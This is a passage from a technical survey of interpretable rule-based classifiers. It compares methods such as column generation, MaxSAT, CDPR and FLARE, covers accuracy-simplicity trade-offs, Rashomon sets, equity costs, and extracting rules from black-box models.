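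The method doesn't need a list of mined rules. It works as follows:

1. Start with a few rules and solve an easier version of the problem that allows fractions of a rule, such as half of "M and not J".
2. Use the solution to calculate how much the loss would fall if each missed case had more cover, and how much a unit of budget is worth.
3. Search all possible rules for the one that would reduce the loss most at these prices, add it and solve the easier problem again.
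4. When no rule would reduce the loss, choose whole rules from those generated so far.

Every real rule set is also a solution to the easier problem, so none can have a lower loss than the fractional optimum. Losses are whole numbers, so if that optimum is 20.3, no rule set can have a loss below 21. A set with a loss of 21 would then be optimal, and one with a loss of 23 would be at most two units worse than the best.

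Even if the process stops early, we can bound how much the missing rules could lower the loss, as long as step 3 has found the best one. Every rule uses at least two units of the budget, so a budget of C allows at most C/2 rules. The missing rules can therefore lower the loss by at most C/2 times the improvement from the best of them.

This guarantee is much more informative than the one from 2016, but it is practical only for small problems. Dash and colleagues put the limit at roughly two thousand cases and a few hundred yes/no features. To finish larger problems within 10 or 20 minutes, they limited the time for step 3 and, for the largest, searched random samples of cases and features. These shortcuts lose the guarantee. Their method gave the best trade-off between accuracy and simplicity on seven of 15 datasets, while each of three rivals did so on at most two.

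### Exact rule sets with SAT and MaxSAT

The SAT method that Yu and colleagues used for decision lists can also find the smallest rule set that classifies every training case correctly. In their sets, a case counts as an error if no rule covers it or if any rule that covers it predicts the wrong class. A set with no training errors therefore has no conflicts or gaps on the training data, although either can occur on new cases.

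The solver first looks for a set of size 1, then size 2, and so on, where size is the number of conditions plus the number of rules. When it finds a set, the earlier failures prove that no smaller one exists. When no set classifies every example correctly, as with the 100 loans, a second version minimises errors plus a penalty for size. It uses MaxSAT, a form of SAT in which the solver may break some requirements for a penalty.

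Yu and colleagues tested the methods on 1,065 training sets from 71 datasets, with a limit of 30 minutes each. When the solver handled all classes together, it found perfect rule sets for 196. Solving each class separately raised this to 350, and minimising the number of rules instead of the total size raised it to 579. With a high penalty for size, the MaxSAT version finished 1,024, nearly as many as RIPPER's 1,048. The MaxSAT models had an average size of 4.2, against 35.1 for RIPPER.

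But the penalty was so high that each extra unit of size had to remove errors on half of the training cases, and more than 400 of the models predicted the same class for every case. On the training sets that every method could handle, average accuracy on new cases was 86% for perfect sets, 81% for RIPPER and 67% for the heavily penalised sets.

In the same study, a smaller model did not always give smaller explanations. Perfect rule sets were about twice as large as perfect decision lists, with an average size of 20.6 against 9.9. But explaining one prediction took 3.3 units with a set and 6.9 with a list, because the reader of a set didn't need to rule out earlier rules. When the models could make errors, explanations were larger for sets, at 3.4 units against 2.1 for lists.

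*MLIC* (Malioutov and Meel, 2018), an earlier MaxSAT method, fixes the number of rules in advance and minimises the number of conditions plus a weight times the number of errors. Malioutov and Meel prove that, at the optimum, raising this weight can never increase the errors or make the model smaller. On five of the nine datasets in their comparison, including one with only 760 cases, average training time reached the solver's limit of 2,000 seconds. On another of the five, census data about income, MLIC's accuracy was 75.5%, while RIPPER reached 85.2% in half a second.

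### Submodular learning without the large constants

Yang and colleagues returned to submodular search but avoided the constants that made the 2016 guarantee empty. They write rules for one class and split the score into a reward and a cost. The reward depends on how many cases of the class the rules cover. The cost depends on wrongly covered cases, the number of conditions and repeated cover of the same correct cases. The method adds one rule at a time, giving more importance to cost at first and shifting towards reward later. If it finds the best rule at every step, it guarantees

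score found ≥ 0.63 × reward of the best set − cost of the best set.

This guarantee can exclude the empty set. Take rules for "default" on the 100 loans, with a penalty of 1 for each wrongly covered loan and each condition, and 0.1 for repeated cover. The best set is the single rule "M and not J", which has a reward of 17.6 and a total penalty of 7.6, so it scores 10. The guaranteed score is 0.63 × 17.6 − 7.6, or about 3.5, while the empty set scores 0. The guarantee is still weak, because if the best set's penalty were more than 63% of its reward, the guaranteed score would be negative and the empty set would satisfy the guarantee again.

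Finding the best rule at every step is also impractical with many features, so Yang and colleagues used an approximate search in their experiments and gave up the guarantee. It generally scored only slightly lower than an exact search, or one that ran for up to ten minutes. With their rule sets, fewer than 5% of cases met more than one rule on 17 of the 20 datasets, whereas with RIPPER more than 20% did on every dataset.

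The table shows their results on the same kind of census data, covering 48,842 people. The column-generation program in the table is a faster version that leaves out the exact search.

| Method | Rules | Conditions in total | Cases covered by more than one rule | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 9.1 | 83 | 0.8% | 84.4% |
| Column generation | 2.0 | 6 | 1.8% | 82.8% |
| RIPPER | 42.7 | 337 | 25.8% | 83.3% |

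The new method removed almost all the overlap and was no less accurate than RIPPER. Column generation gave up 1.6 points of accuracy for a model that a person could memorise. But the 9.1 rules are long, with about nine conditions each.

### CDPR: guarantees about coverage

A rule set can have little overlap because its rules cover few cases. Antony and colleagues addressed this in June 2026 with CDPR, which tries to cover as many cases as possible. The user sets a minimum accuracy for each rule, a maximum number of conditions, a maximum number of rules (γ) and the maximum share of a rule's cases that another rule may also cover (β). These limits are easier to understand than the seven weights in the 2016 method.

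Their main algorithm, GRA, picks the rule that covers the most cases, discards every rule that overlaps it too much and repeats. The published theorem says that GRA covers at least

1 − (1 − (1 − β) / (γ(1 + dβ)))^γ

of what the best permitted set covers. Here d is the smallest number of excessively overlapping rules for any rule that GRA picks.

A small example contradicts this theorem. Suppose β is 10% and the set may have ten rules. One candidate covers 100 cases. Ten others cover 99 cases each and have no cases in common, but each shares ten with the first. GRA picks the first rule and has to discard the others, because ten is more than 10% of 99. By the formula, GRA should reach at least 37% of the best coverage, but it covers only 100 cases, about 10% of the 990 that the ten discarded rules would have covered.

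The second algorithm, GDY, is faster and replaces the strict limit on overlap with a penalty. It aims to maximise coverage plus λ × (N − average overlap), and is guaranteed to reach at least a quarter of the best possible score. As in the 2016 work, the empty set can satisfy the guarantee. It scores λN, and no set can score more than N + λN, so it reaches a quarter of the best score whenever λ is at least 1/3. Antony and colleagues used values of λ from 1 to 500, all above this threshold.

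The experimental results are more encouraging than the theory. The table gives averages over 12 datasets, with between 303 and 145,028 cases.

| | GRA | GDY | 2016 method | RIPPER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 85% | 84% | 82% | 80% |
| Cases covered by a rule | 97% | 91% | 35% | 31% |
| Rules | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 |

Rule sets with similar accuracy can differ widely in coverage. On the census data, the 2016 method used nine rules and reached 81% accuracy, but the rules covered only 6% of people, so the other 94% received the default class. GRA also used nine rules and reached 82% accuracy, but its rules covered 90% of people.

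The comparison may be unfair to the 2016 method, which left only 13% of the medical cases uncovered when its developers tuned it with a limit on uncovered cases. The tests also don't show that CDPR produces little overlap, because they allowed two rules to share between 40% and 80% of a rule's cover, and the published tables don't report how much the learned rules overlapped.

### Letting rules overlap

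Some methods allow rules to overlap but interpret the overlap differently. When several rules apply to a case, Yang and van Leeuwen's model pools the past cases of all of them. They choose rules by description length, as Classy does for lists. Their search keeps some partial rules that still cover many cases, because a search that looks only at the immediate gain tends to narrow rules too quickly. It also checks whether a new rule would leave the remaining cases hard to describe. They don't guarantee that the search finds the best set, and they note that finding even one optimal rule is NP-hard.

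Differentiable rule learners let all the rules contribute to a prediction. They learn rules by gradient descent, which trains neural networks by adjusting numbers in small steps to reduce error. A rule normally either applies or doesn't, so small changes to those numbers often have no effect. These learners therefore use a smooth approximation of the rules during training. Qiao and colleagues' rule-set network was an early example.

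*What Do Differentiable Rule Learners Need?* introduced FLARE in November 2026, which keeps some of this smoothness in the finished model. A condition such as "age is young adult" can be partly true, for example 0.92 for someone aged 27. Each rule adds or subtracts points for a class in proportion to how far its conditions hold. The model sums the points from all the rules and predicts the class with the highest total, so it doesn't need a way to choose between overlapping rules.

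The study tested FLARE on two collections, CC18 (42 datasets) and TabArena (38 tasks). The first score below is the average F1 over the classes, and the second is AUC on the two-class tasks.

| Method | Rules | CC18, F1 | TabArena, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLARE, full version | up to 960 | 77.7 | 0.825 |
| FLARE, small version | about 33 | 74.0 | 0.794 |
| RRL, an earlier differentiable learner | not listed | 70.0 | 0.767 |
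| Qiao and colleagues' network | not listed | 66.1 | 0.628 |
| RIPPER | not listed | 66.6 | 0.654 |
| Random forest | not applicable | 77.8 | 0.828 |
| CatBoost, a black box of many trees | not applicable | 78.8 | 0.850 |

The full version matches a random forest, but it averages eight models of 120 rules each, which is too many for a person to read. The small version has an average of 1.4 conditions per rule and still does better than the earlier rule learners in the table.

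Much of the improvement comes from the points, not from finding better rules. A model that used randomly generated rules and learned only their points was more accurate than every published differentiable rule learner tested. It is therefore risky to read a single FLARE rule as a discovery about the data, since a different collection of rules might have worked nearly as well.

FLARE's rules are also not meant to decide a case alone. To check a prediction, a reader has to work out how far each of about 33 rules applies, multiply that by the rule's points and add the results. The researchers did not test whether people can understand the model, or whether retraining it produces the same rules.

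## Deciding how much accuracy to give up for simplicity

Most of the methods above let the user decide how many extra errors to accept for a shorter model. In CORELS, the user does this by setting λ, the amount each rule adds to a list's score.

### What λ means

A rule stays in the best list only if removing it would raise the error rate by more than λ. The error rate is a share of all cases, so with λ = 0.02 and 1,000 cases, each rule has to prevent more than 20 errors. On the 100 loans, the first rule prevents 12 errors and the second prevents 2.

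| Rules in the list | Fewest errors | Score | Best choice when λ is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35 | 0.35 | above 0.12 |
| 1 | 23 | 0.23 + λ | between 0.02 and 0.12 |
| 2 | 21 | 0.21 + 2λ | below 0.02 |

A lender can therefore set λ by deciding how many more wrong decisions per 100 it would accept to shorten the policy by one rule. This works only if all errors cost about the same. The second loan rule avoids five defaults and wrongly refuses three borrowers who would have repaid. If a default costs five times as much as a wrong refusal, the rule saves 25 − 3 = 22 times the cost of a wrong refusal, and the lender should probably keep it even at a λ that would otherwise remove it.

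The penalty also works against small groups. A rule can't prevent more errors than the number of cases it decides, so with λ = 0.02, no rule for a group of 2% of patients or fewer can reduce error by more than its penalty, even if the model is wrong about all of them without it. A hospital that worries about a rare condition needs a smaller λ or extra weight on errors for those patients.

Some list sizes may not score best at any λ. Suppose the best lists with zero, one and two rules make 40, 38 and 20 errors per 100 cases. The two-rule list scores best when λ is below 0.10 and the empty list scores best when λ is above it, so a user who tries every λ never sees the one-rule list. Bertsimas and colleagues point out that this is a general weakness of combining two aims in a weighted sum. To see every size, the user can instead set a maximum number of rules and find the best list for each maximum.

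### Tracing accuracy against size

On the training cases, a longer list always looks at least as good, because the best list of up to five rules can't make more errors than the best list of up to four. The comparison therefore needs cases that the learner has not used:

1. Divide the cases into a training set, a validation set and a test set.
2. On the training set, learn the best list with at most one rule, then at most two, and so on.
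3. Measure each list's error rate on the validation set and plot it against the number of rules.
4. Choose the shortest list whose error rate is close enough to the lowest.
5. Measure the chosen list once on the test set. Its validation result may be flattering, because a lucky result makes a list more likely to win.

For step 4, many analysts accept any list within one standard error of the lowest error rate. A more precise method is to compare two lists only on the cases where they disagree. The one-rule and two-rule loan lists disagree about 8 borrowers in 100, and the longer list is right about 5 of them. If new borrowers follow the same pattern, the longer list should make two fewer errors on 100 validation loans, with a standard error of about three, so the difference could easily be chance. On 1,000 loans it should make 20 fewer, with a standard error of about nine. A lender with only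 100 validation loans can't tell whether the second rule helps, and may as well leave it out.

Bertsimas and colleagues call this trade-off the price of interpretability. They write c(m) for a model's cost, such as its number of errors, and L(m) for how hard it is to interpret. For each level ℓ, they look for the model that

minimises c(m) subject to L(m) ≤ ℓ.

Solving this for every ℓ gives the Pareto front, the models that can't be made more accurate without becoming less interpretable, or more interpretable without becoming less accurate. The amount of accuracy given up depends on how L is defined. L can count rules, but Bertsimas and colleagues also want a model to make sense to someone who has read only part of it. They build the model in steps and add up its error after each one, multiplying the error after step k by γ^k. A large γ makes the number of steps matter most, while a small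 γ favours models that have low error after the first few steps.

Two of the earlier loan lists, each with two rules and 21 errors, show the difference. In the first list, a reader who stops after "if M and not J, default" and predicts "repay" for everyone else makes 23 errors. In the second, a reader who stops after "if J and I, repay" still makes 35, because most of the other borrowers repaid too, so the best prediction for them is also "repay". With γ = 1, the first list scores 23 + 21 = 44 and the second 35 + 21 = 56, so the first is easier to interpret by this measure.

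Choosing the most accurate first step can make the two-step model less accurate. In an example that predicts children's ages from height and weight, the best two-step model has an error of 1.13 after one step and 0.25 after two. Choosing the best first step gives an error of 0.42, but the second step then reduces it only to 0.39.

### What the 2016 rule sets gave up

Lakkaraju and colleagues compared their rule sets with other models on three tasks: predicting what defendants would do on bail, whether students would finish school on time, and which of six diseases a patient had. They measured AUC (area under the ROC curve), the ranking score from the pneumonia study, here on a scale where guessing scores 50. The ROC curve plots the share of correctly flagged cases against the share of false alarms as the threshold for flagging a case falls. For tasks with more than two classes, they compared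 each class with all the others and averaged the results.

| Model | Bail | School | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule set, 2016 method | 69.8 | 75.1 | 61.2 |
| Bayesian rule list | 67.2 | 72.5 | 59.2 |
| CN2 rules | 71.0 | 76.4 | 64.8 |
| Decision tree | 70.1 | 75.3 | 63.3 |
| Logistic regression | 66.4 | 73.8 | 60.0 |
| Random forest | 70.9 | 77.1 | 63.9 |
| Gradient boosting | 71.2 | 77.2 | 64.2 |

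Gradient boosting builds many small trees, each of which corrects the errors of those before it. It beat the rule sets by 1.5 to 3 points. The gap on the medical data is larger than it looks, because boosting was only 14 points better than guessing and the rule set lost about a fifth of that lead.

On the medical data, most of the 2016 method's loss of accuracy relative to boosting came from keeping the rules few and short, rather than from using rules. CN2 also produces rules, and it scored higher than boosting, but it needed 38 rules with an average of 9.8 conditions each. The 2016 method used 12 rules with an average of 3.2. Removing the terms that reward few and short rules doubled the average rule length and raised the AUC from 61.2 to 63.6, which closed four fifths of the gap to boosting. Removing the terms that discourage overlap hardly changed the AUC (61.0).

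The paper's comparison of rule lengths needs more care. It gives the Bayesian list an average of 8.5 conditions per rule, but this count includes the conditions of all preceding rules. If the list's 11 rules were equally long, each would have only about 1.4 conditions of its own. The paper reports an average of 8.6 for CBA, an older list method that produced 32 rules. Counted the same way, those rules would average at least 16.5 conditions, because the first would have at least one, the second at least two, and so on up to 32. The researchers must have counted CBA's conditions differently or made a mistake.

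AUC can also make a short list look worse than its decisions are. The two-rule loan list has the highest possible accuracy, 79%, but its AUC is 75. Ranking borrowers by the default rates of all eight rows in the loan table would give an AUC of 83. The list has only three levels of risk and puts 72 of the 100 borrowers in the same one, so it can't rank those 72 by risk. That would be a disadvantage for a lender who sets interest rates by risk, but not for one who only accepts or refuses borrowers.

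### Why the cost is often small

In *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019) offer a theory of why simple models often do nearly as well as complex ones. Their theory uses the Rashomon set, which contains the models whose error is within a chosen margin θ of the best model's. The Rashomon ratio is the share of all models of a given kind that belong to this set. They argue that when this ratio is large, at least one of the good models is probably simple.

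The three loan features allow 256 classifiers, and the best makes 21 errors. With θ = 0.05, the Rashomon set contains every classifier with up to 26 errors. Five of the 256 qualify, a ratio of 2%. Two of the five need only one rule: "if M and not J, default", with 23 errors, and "if M and not I, default", with 25.

If simple models were a random sample of all models, the theory would be easy to apply. With a ratio of 1%, a random sample of 459 models would have only a 1% chance of containing no good one. Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that real simple models are not a random sample, so their main theorem replaces this idea with two assumptions:

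- The measure of error is bounded and changes smoothly, so similar models have similar errors.
- For every good complex model, there is a simple model within a distance δ of it.

If we choose good complex models so that any two are more than 2δ apart, the Rashomon set then contains at least as many simple models as the complex ones we chose. A larger Rashomon set usually lets us choose more such complex models.

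The result depends mostly on the second assumption. If a simple model lies close enough to the best complex one, smoothness alone makes it nearly as accurate, however small the Rashomon set is. The size of the set matters only for showing that there are many such models. The first assumption, smoothness, fits rule lists poorly because the number of errors jumps whenever a prediction flips. Another theorem in the paper does not need smoothness, but it assumes that a simple model is among the truly good ones, which nobody can check in practice, according to the paper.

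The experiments are more useful than the theorems for someone with a dataset. Semenova and colleagues ran five standard learning methods on 38 datasets and estimated the Rashomon ratio among decision trees of depth seven. Where the ratio was largest, all five methods performed within roughly five percentage points of each other, and the simple ones generalized well to new data. An analyst can therefore run a few standard methods first, and if logistic regression does as well as boosting, a search for a short rule list is more likely to succeed. However, five points is wider than any of the gaps between rule sets and boosting reported in 2016, so the result doesn't show that the loss of accuracy from using a simple model is negligible.

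They also propose a way to choose a model's size. As trees get deeper, the lowest error falls at first while the Rashomon ratio stays level or rises. After a certain depth, the error barely changes and the ratio falls. They found this pattern in all 52 datasets they tried, including 14 with numerical outcomes. The turning point was often a good choice of size.

### How noise favours simple models

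A later paper tries to explain why Rashomon ratios are large in areas such as medicine and criminal justice. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, describe four steps:

1. Chance affects the recorded outcomes, which makes a model's measured error more variable.
2. Models then do worse on new cases than on the training cases.
3. An analyst who uses cross-validation notices this and switches to a simpler kind of model.
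4. The simpler kind has a larger Rashomon ratio, so an even simpler model may do as well.

Suppose two models have true error rates of 5% and 10%, and chance then flips 20% of the recorded outcomes. Their measured error rates become 23% and 26% on average, so the gap shrinks from five percentage points to three. On 400 cases, the standard error of the better model's measured error also rises from 1.1 to 2.1 points. Both changes make the better model harder to identify.

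The basic proof of the first step assumes that random noise flips each outcome independently, with the same probability below one half, and that the analyst measures accuracy by counting errors. The paper extends the proof to some other kinds of noise, including noise that is greater for some groups. It proves the fourth step for decision trees under further assumptions and supports it with experiments on 19 datasets. The third step is an assumption about people. In the paper's simulations, cross-validation did choose shallower trees as noise increased. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) adds that the argument applies even when a complex process produced the data.

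Noise is a good reason to try a simple model, but the simpler model may still be hard to read. An analyst who responds to noise by using shallower trees in a random forest still has a black box. Noise is also a weaker reason to simplify when there are more cases, because more data makes small differences between models easier to detect. And some apparent noise comes from missing information, which an analyst could collect.

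### Where the cost is large

Rules are an inefficient way to add up evidence. Suppose that a patient has a disease if at least three of six signs are present. A rule for the disease must require at least three signs, or it would also cover someone with too few. Now take a patient with exactly three signs. A rule that covers this patient can't require any other sign, so it must require exactly those three. There are

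6 × 5 × 4 / (3 × 2 × 1) = 20

ways to choose three signs from six, and each needs its own rule. Rules for the healthy class need 15 rules of four conditions each, because a healthy patient lacks at least four signs. A scoring system needs one line: count the signs and diagnose the disease at three. With "at least 8 of 16", the number of rules for the disease rises to 12,870.

A shorter model loses a lot of accuracy here. If each sign is independently present in half of all patients, the best single rule misclassifies a quarter of them. This helps explain why physicians use so many scoring systems, and why additive models do well when many features each contribute a little.

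Smooth boundaries cause a similar problem. Suppose two features are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the class depends on whether their sum is above 1. The true boundary is a diagonal line, which a weighted sum of the two features can match without error, but rules of the form "x at least a and y at least b" can only approximate it with a staircase. With k such rules, the lowest possible error rate is 1/(4k + 2), so one rule gets about 17% of cases wrong at best, and reaching 1% takes 25 rules.

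Parity is harder still. Suppose the class depends on whether the number of "yes" answers to six questions is odd, and all combinations of answers are equally common. A rule that leaves out any question covers as many odd cases as even ones, so it is no better than guessing. A perfect set needs 32 rules of six conditions. Simple scoring doesn't work either, because each extra "yes" reverses the class. The practical solution is to record a better feature, such as whether the number of "yes" answers is odd.

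The features available in images and raw text are a poor basis for rules. A condition on the brightness of one pixel means nothing to a reader and may stop holding if the object moves slightly. Words have meanings, but the evidence in a document is usually spread across many of them. Naylor, French and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Explainability in NLP and Analyzing Algorithms for Performance-Explainability Tradeoff*, predicted deaths in hospital from notes about patients at admission.

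| Model | AUC |
|---|---|
| BigBird, a neural language model | 83.6 |
| Logistic regression | 81.1 |
| Random forest | 79.3 |
| Additive model | 76.5 |
| 50 weighted rules | 73.5 |
| Decision tree from an exact search, stopped after an hour | 51.0 |
| CORELS and Bayesian rule lists | did not finish |

The rules scored ten points below the language model and logistic regression scored 2.5 points below it, so most of the loss came from using a few rules instead of weights on many words. These results are five years old, and newer language models would probably widen the gap. The tree's score mainly reflects a search that ran out of time.

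When a task needs many rules, a designer can still keep the number per prediction low. *Learning Locally Interpretable Rule Ensemble* (Kanamori, 2023) does this for models that add up the weights of all the rules that apply to a case. Its method penalises both the total number of rules and the number that apply to each case. In an example with income data, an average of 1.1 rules applied to each person, compared with 3.8 for an earlier method, and accuracy was 84.2% compared with 83.0%. This helps someone who wants a reason for one decision, but an auditor still has to read the whole model.

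### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

The most accurate models for tabular data have changed since Rudin argued in 2018 that readable models can usually match black boxes. When *TabArena* introduced a benchmark of 51 datasets in June 2025, tuned neural networks and boosted trees led its ranking. By November 2026, tabular foundation models, which are neural networks pretrained on many tables, were far ahead. A user gives such a network some labelled cases, and it predicts the classes of new ones, often without further training.

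On the 99-method leaderboard in *TabAbax* (2026), the top method, a foundation model called Kumo-Tabular, won 95% of its comparisons with other methods. CatBoost, the leading boosted-tree method, won 56% even after tuning and combining several versions. On average, the best method on a dataset had an error 21% lower than CatBoost's and 4% lower than Kumo-Tabular's. According to *Position* (2026), the benchmark bases this error on AUC for two-class tasks, so a 20% reduction could mean a rise from 0.85 to 0.88. The order at the top changes quickly. *Seldon TFM family* (2026), also from November, ranks another foundation model, LimiX-2, ahead of Kumo-Tabular.

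*A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) found a smaller gap between TabPFN, a foundation model, and the boosted-tree method XGBoost on 49 classification datasets. TabPFN's average score was 0.854 and XGBoost's was 0.828, with a 95% interval of 0.010 to 0.047 for the difference.

In the FLARE study described earlier, which used tasks from the same benchmark, CatBoost had an average AUC of 0.850 on two-class tasks. If foundation models reduce CatBoost's error on these tasks by as much as they do on the leaderboard, they would reach roughly 0.87 or 0.88, about eight points above FLARE's small version and more than 20 above RIPPER. This estimate is rough because it combines two studies with different settings, and the leaderboard average includes tasks that predict numbers.

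These averages weaken Rudin's claim as a general statement about tabular data, but it can still hold for a particular dataset. On the COMPAS data, for example, CORELS lists were as accurate as eight other methods. RIPPER's low average may also partly reflect how it estimates probabilities, because having few levels of risk lowers a model's AUC.

Readable models also vary in accuracy. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) tested 16 of them on 216 datasets. For predicting numbers, additive models and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, performed best. A dataset's characteristics helped to forecast the ranking. For classification, the ranking was harder to forecast, so an analyst has to try several kinds of model. Methods that directly optimise for a small model took significantly longer to train.

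Better learning methods can make a small model more accurate without making it larger. *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles* (2025) took small rule sets from boosted trees and found they were consistently more accurate than compact tree models learned directly from the data.

Some reports of rules beating black boxes come from easy tasks. In *SR4-Fit*, Murali Krishnan and Hougen (2026) predicted which party would win seats in the US House of Representatives. Their weighted rules were 99.8–99.9% accurate on three versions of the data, compared with 99.2–99.5% for a random forest. Every version included the percentages of registered Democrats and Republicans in the district. When a task is so easy that most models are almost always right, choosing a simpler one loses little accuracy. For a lender, results on data as noisy as its own are more useful.

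### A cost in equity

Simplifying a model can reduce fairness as well as accuracy. In *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018) study a decision-maker who ranks applicants from an advantaged and a disadvantaged group and accepts a fixed share from the top. They define efficiency as the average true value of the people accepted, such as their chance of repaying a loan, and equity as the share of those people who come from the disadvantaged group.

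A simple model divides applicants into cells. Each cell fixes some features and ignores the rest, and everyone in it receives the cell's average value. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that another model always exists that is at least as good on both measures at every acceptance rate, and better on both at some rate. The theorem has these conditions:

- Applicants with the same features have the same true value, whichever group they belong to.
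- The higher the value of a combination of features, the larger the advantaged group's share of the people who have it.
- No two different sets of applicants have the same average value by coincidence.
- The model knows the true average of each cell.
- At least one cell contains applicants with different true values.
- The better model may be more complex and may use group membership.

The cells of a decision list don't always have this form, because "else" can leave irregular sets of cases. But a more general version of the theorem covers any model that ignores group membership, including such lists.

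This invented example shows how the improvement works. A lender has 100 applicants from an advantaged group and 100 from a disadvantaged group. Sixty of the advantaged applicants have a high income, compared with 20 of the disadvantaged applicants. People with a high income have a 90% chance of repaying, and others have a 70% chance. The lender can make 50 loans, and its simple policy ignores income and group, so it chooses applicants at random.

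| Who gets the 50 loans | Expected repayment | Share from the disadvantaged group |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone, at random | 78% | 50% |
| People with a high income, at random | 90% | 25% |
| The advantaged group, at random | 82% | 0% |
| First the 20 disadvantaged people with a high income, then anyone else at random | 82% | 67% |

The last policy beats the first on both measures. It picks out people whom the first undervalued by averaging them with others. The second policy is also more complex than the first, but it halves the disadvantaged group's share, so complexity alone doesn't make a policy fairer.

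The third policy illustrates a second theorem. An applicant's group adds no information about repayment when the lender considers income, but it helps predict repayment when the lender ignores income, because the advantaged group has more people with a high income. Simplifying the model has therefore given a lender that cares only about repayment a reason to discriminate. Kleinberg and Mullainathan connect this with a field experiment by Agan and Starr on laws that stop employers from asking about criminal records, which found that racial differences in callbacks increased after the laws took effect.

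The theorems don't establish how large the improvement is, and it may be too small to matter. They also assume that the lender knows the true averages, but a real lender has to estimate them, and estimates for small groups are unreliable. In some settings, the law forbids using group membership, which the better policy may require. The theorems also give no reason to prefer black boxes. The better policy in the example adds a single rule, which anyone can read, while a black box that used income but not group would resemble the second policy. Equally accurate models can differ in how they treat groups, so a lender that wants an equitable policy has to measure equity directly, whatever the size of its model.

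## Extracting rules from a black box and measuring how well they match it

When a readable model would cost too much accuracy, or the black box belongs to someone else, researchers can keep the black box and fit rules to its outputs. The learning methods described above can all do this if the outputs take the place of recorded outcomes:

1. Choose some inputs, such as past loan applications.
2. Run the black box on each input and record its output.
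3. Learn rules that predict those outputs.
4. Run the rules and the black box on inputs that played no part in step 3. The share on which they agree is the fidelity.

Extracting rules from a black box is in one respect easier than learning them from real outcomes, which can differ between borrowers with identical features. Most black boxes always give the same answer to the same input, so a long enough set of rules over the same features can match them exactly. Fidelity is limited mainly by how many rules, and how complex, a reader will accept. In an example from *ReasonX* (2026), a surrogate tree agreed with a boosted-tree model on 92.1% of cases. A deeper tree would have matched the model better but produced more complex rules.

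### Asking about new inputs

A lender can't find out whether an imaginary borrower would have repaid, but anyone with access to a black box can ask what it would predict for one. Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (1996), used this in TREPAN, a program that describes a neural network as a decision tree. Ordinary tree learners run short of data, because each test passes only some of the cases down each branch. One of the datasets had 303 heart patients, so after four tests an average branch would hold about 19. TREPAN invents further patients who meet all the conditions on the branch, until it has at least 1,000, and asks the network to classify them before it chooses the next test. It always extends the branch with the highest value of

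share of cases that reach the branch × (1 − fidelity on those cases).

TREPAN's tests can also take the form "at least two of these three conditions", which avoids many of the rules otherwise needed to count evidence. Its trees used at most 15 tests and agreed with the networks on 86–96% of test cases across four datasets. On the heart data, the extracted tree was 81.8% accurate, compared with 84.5% for the network and 71.0% for an ordinary tree learned from the recorded outcomes. Copying a black box can thus produce a more accurate readable model than learning from the data directly, probably because the network has already smoothed out some of the noise and can label as many examples as the learner needs.

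TREPAN draws each feature separately, so it can generate a 19-year-old with 30 years in the same job. *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (Bastani, Kim and Bastani, 2017) reduced this problem by modelling the data as several clusters and drawing new inputs from those. Its method generates only inputs that reach the branch being grown. An older method generated inputs freely and discarded those that didn't reach the branch, so collecting 1,000 examples for a branch that one input in 1,000 reaches would take about a million attempts. The new trees had higher fidelity than ordinary decision trees in all 12 comparisons. They were also more stable. With 20,000 samples, two extracted trees had the same test in 67% of positions on average, compared with 25% for the older method.

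One of these trees described a random forest that predicted diabetes. Among patients over 50 with high cholesterol, it rated those with certain unrelated diagnoses, such as a fungal nail infection, as low-risk. A physician suggested that these patients had at least seen a doctor, who might have advised them on preventing diabetes. As with asthma and pneumonia, the pattern could lead a hospital to withhold help from people who need it. The researchers confirmed that the pattern was in both the data and the forest, a check that the pneumonia team never made on its network. The forest predicted poorly, with an F1 score of 0.24, so even a tree that matches it closely describes an unreliable model.

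Invented inputs can also be impossible. Burger added random noise to census records, as some explanation methods do, and about 73% of the resulting records contained physically impossible values, such as a negative capital gain. Preserving the correlations between features did not help. Capital gains and capital losses are both zero for most people, and adding symmetrical noise to two zeros makes at least one negative about three times in four. Rules that describe the black box's behaviour on such inputs are of no use to the reader. Resampling complete real records avoids the problem, but the rules can then describe only people who resemble those already in the data.

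### How MUSE builds an explanation

*Faithful and Customizable Explanations of Black Box Models* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2019) introduced MUSE, which uses recorded cases to build a two-level rule set. The outer rules define groups, and the inner rules describe how the black box treats each group. The same four researchers had already published the same rule format and objective, under the name BETA, in *Interpretable & Explorable Approximations of Black Box Models* (2017).

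MUSE first mines combinations of conditions that cover at least 1% of the cases. Any of them can serve as an outer condition or as part of an inner rule. It then looks for the combination of rules with the best weighted total of five counts:

| Aim | What MUSE counts |
|---|---|
| Fidelity | cases in each rule's cover that the black box puts in a different class |
| No ambiguity | cases shared by each pair of rules |
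| No gaps | cases that at least one rule covers |
| Short rules | all conditions, with the outer ones counted again for each inner rule |
| Separate levels | features that appear in both the outer and the inner conditions |

Covered cases add to the total and the other four counts reduce it. The user also sets hard limits. In the published experiments, an explanation could have at most 20 rules and five groups, and each outer condition or inner rule could combine at most seven tests.

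To see how the counts interact, suppose the black box is the three-line loan list, which refuses borrowers with a missed payment unless they have both a settled job and a high income. The table shows the scores for three explanations of it, all with "settled job" and "no settled job" as the groups. Every weight is 1, and the scores leave out the constants that keep the terms non-negative.

| Explanation | Conditions | Overlap | Covered | Disagreements | Score |
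|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The five-rule policy given earlier | 11 | 36 | 100 | 0 | 53 |
| The same, with "if M and I, repay" instead of "if I, repay" | 12 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 88 |
| In both groups: if M, default; if not M, repay | 8 | 0 | 100 | 12 | 80 |

The first explanation loses points because two of its rules apply to the same 18 loans, and the formula counts each pair of rules twice. Adding one condition removes the overlap. The third explanation is the shortest, but it fails to predict acceptance for the 12 borrowers whom the black box accepts despite a missed payment, so its fidelity is 88%.

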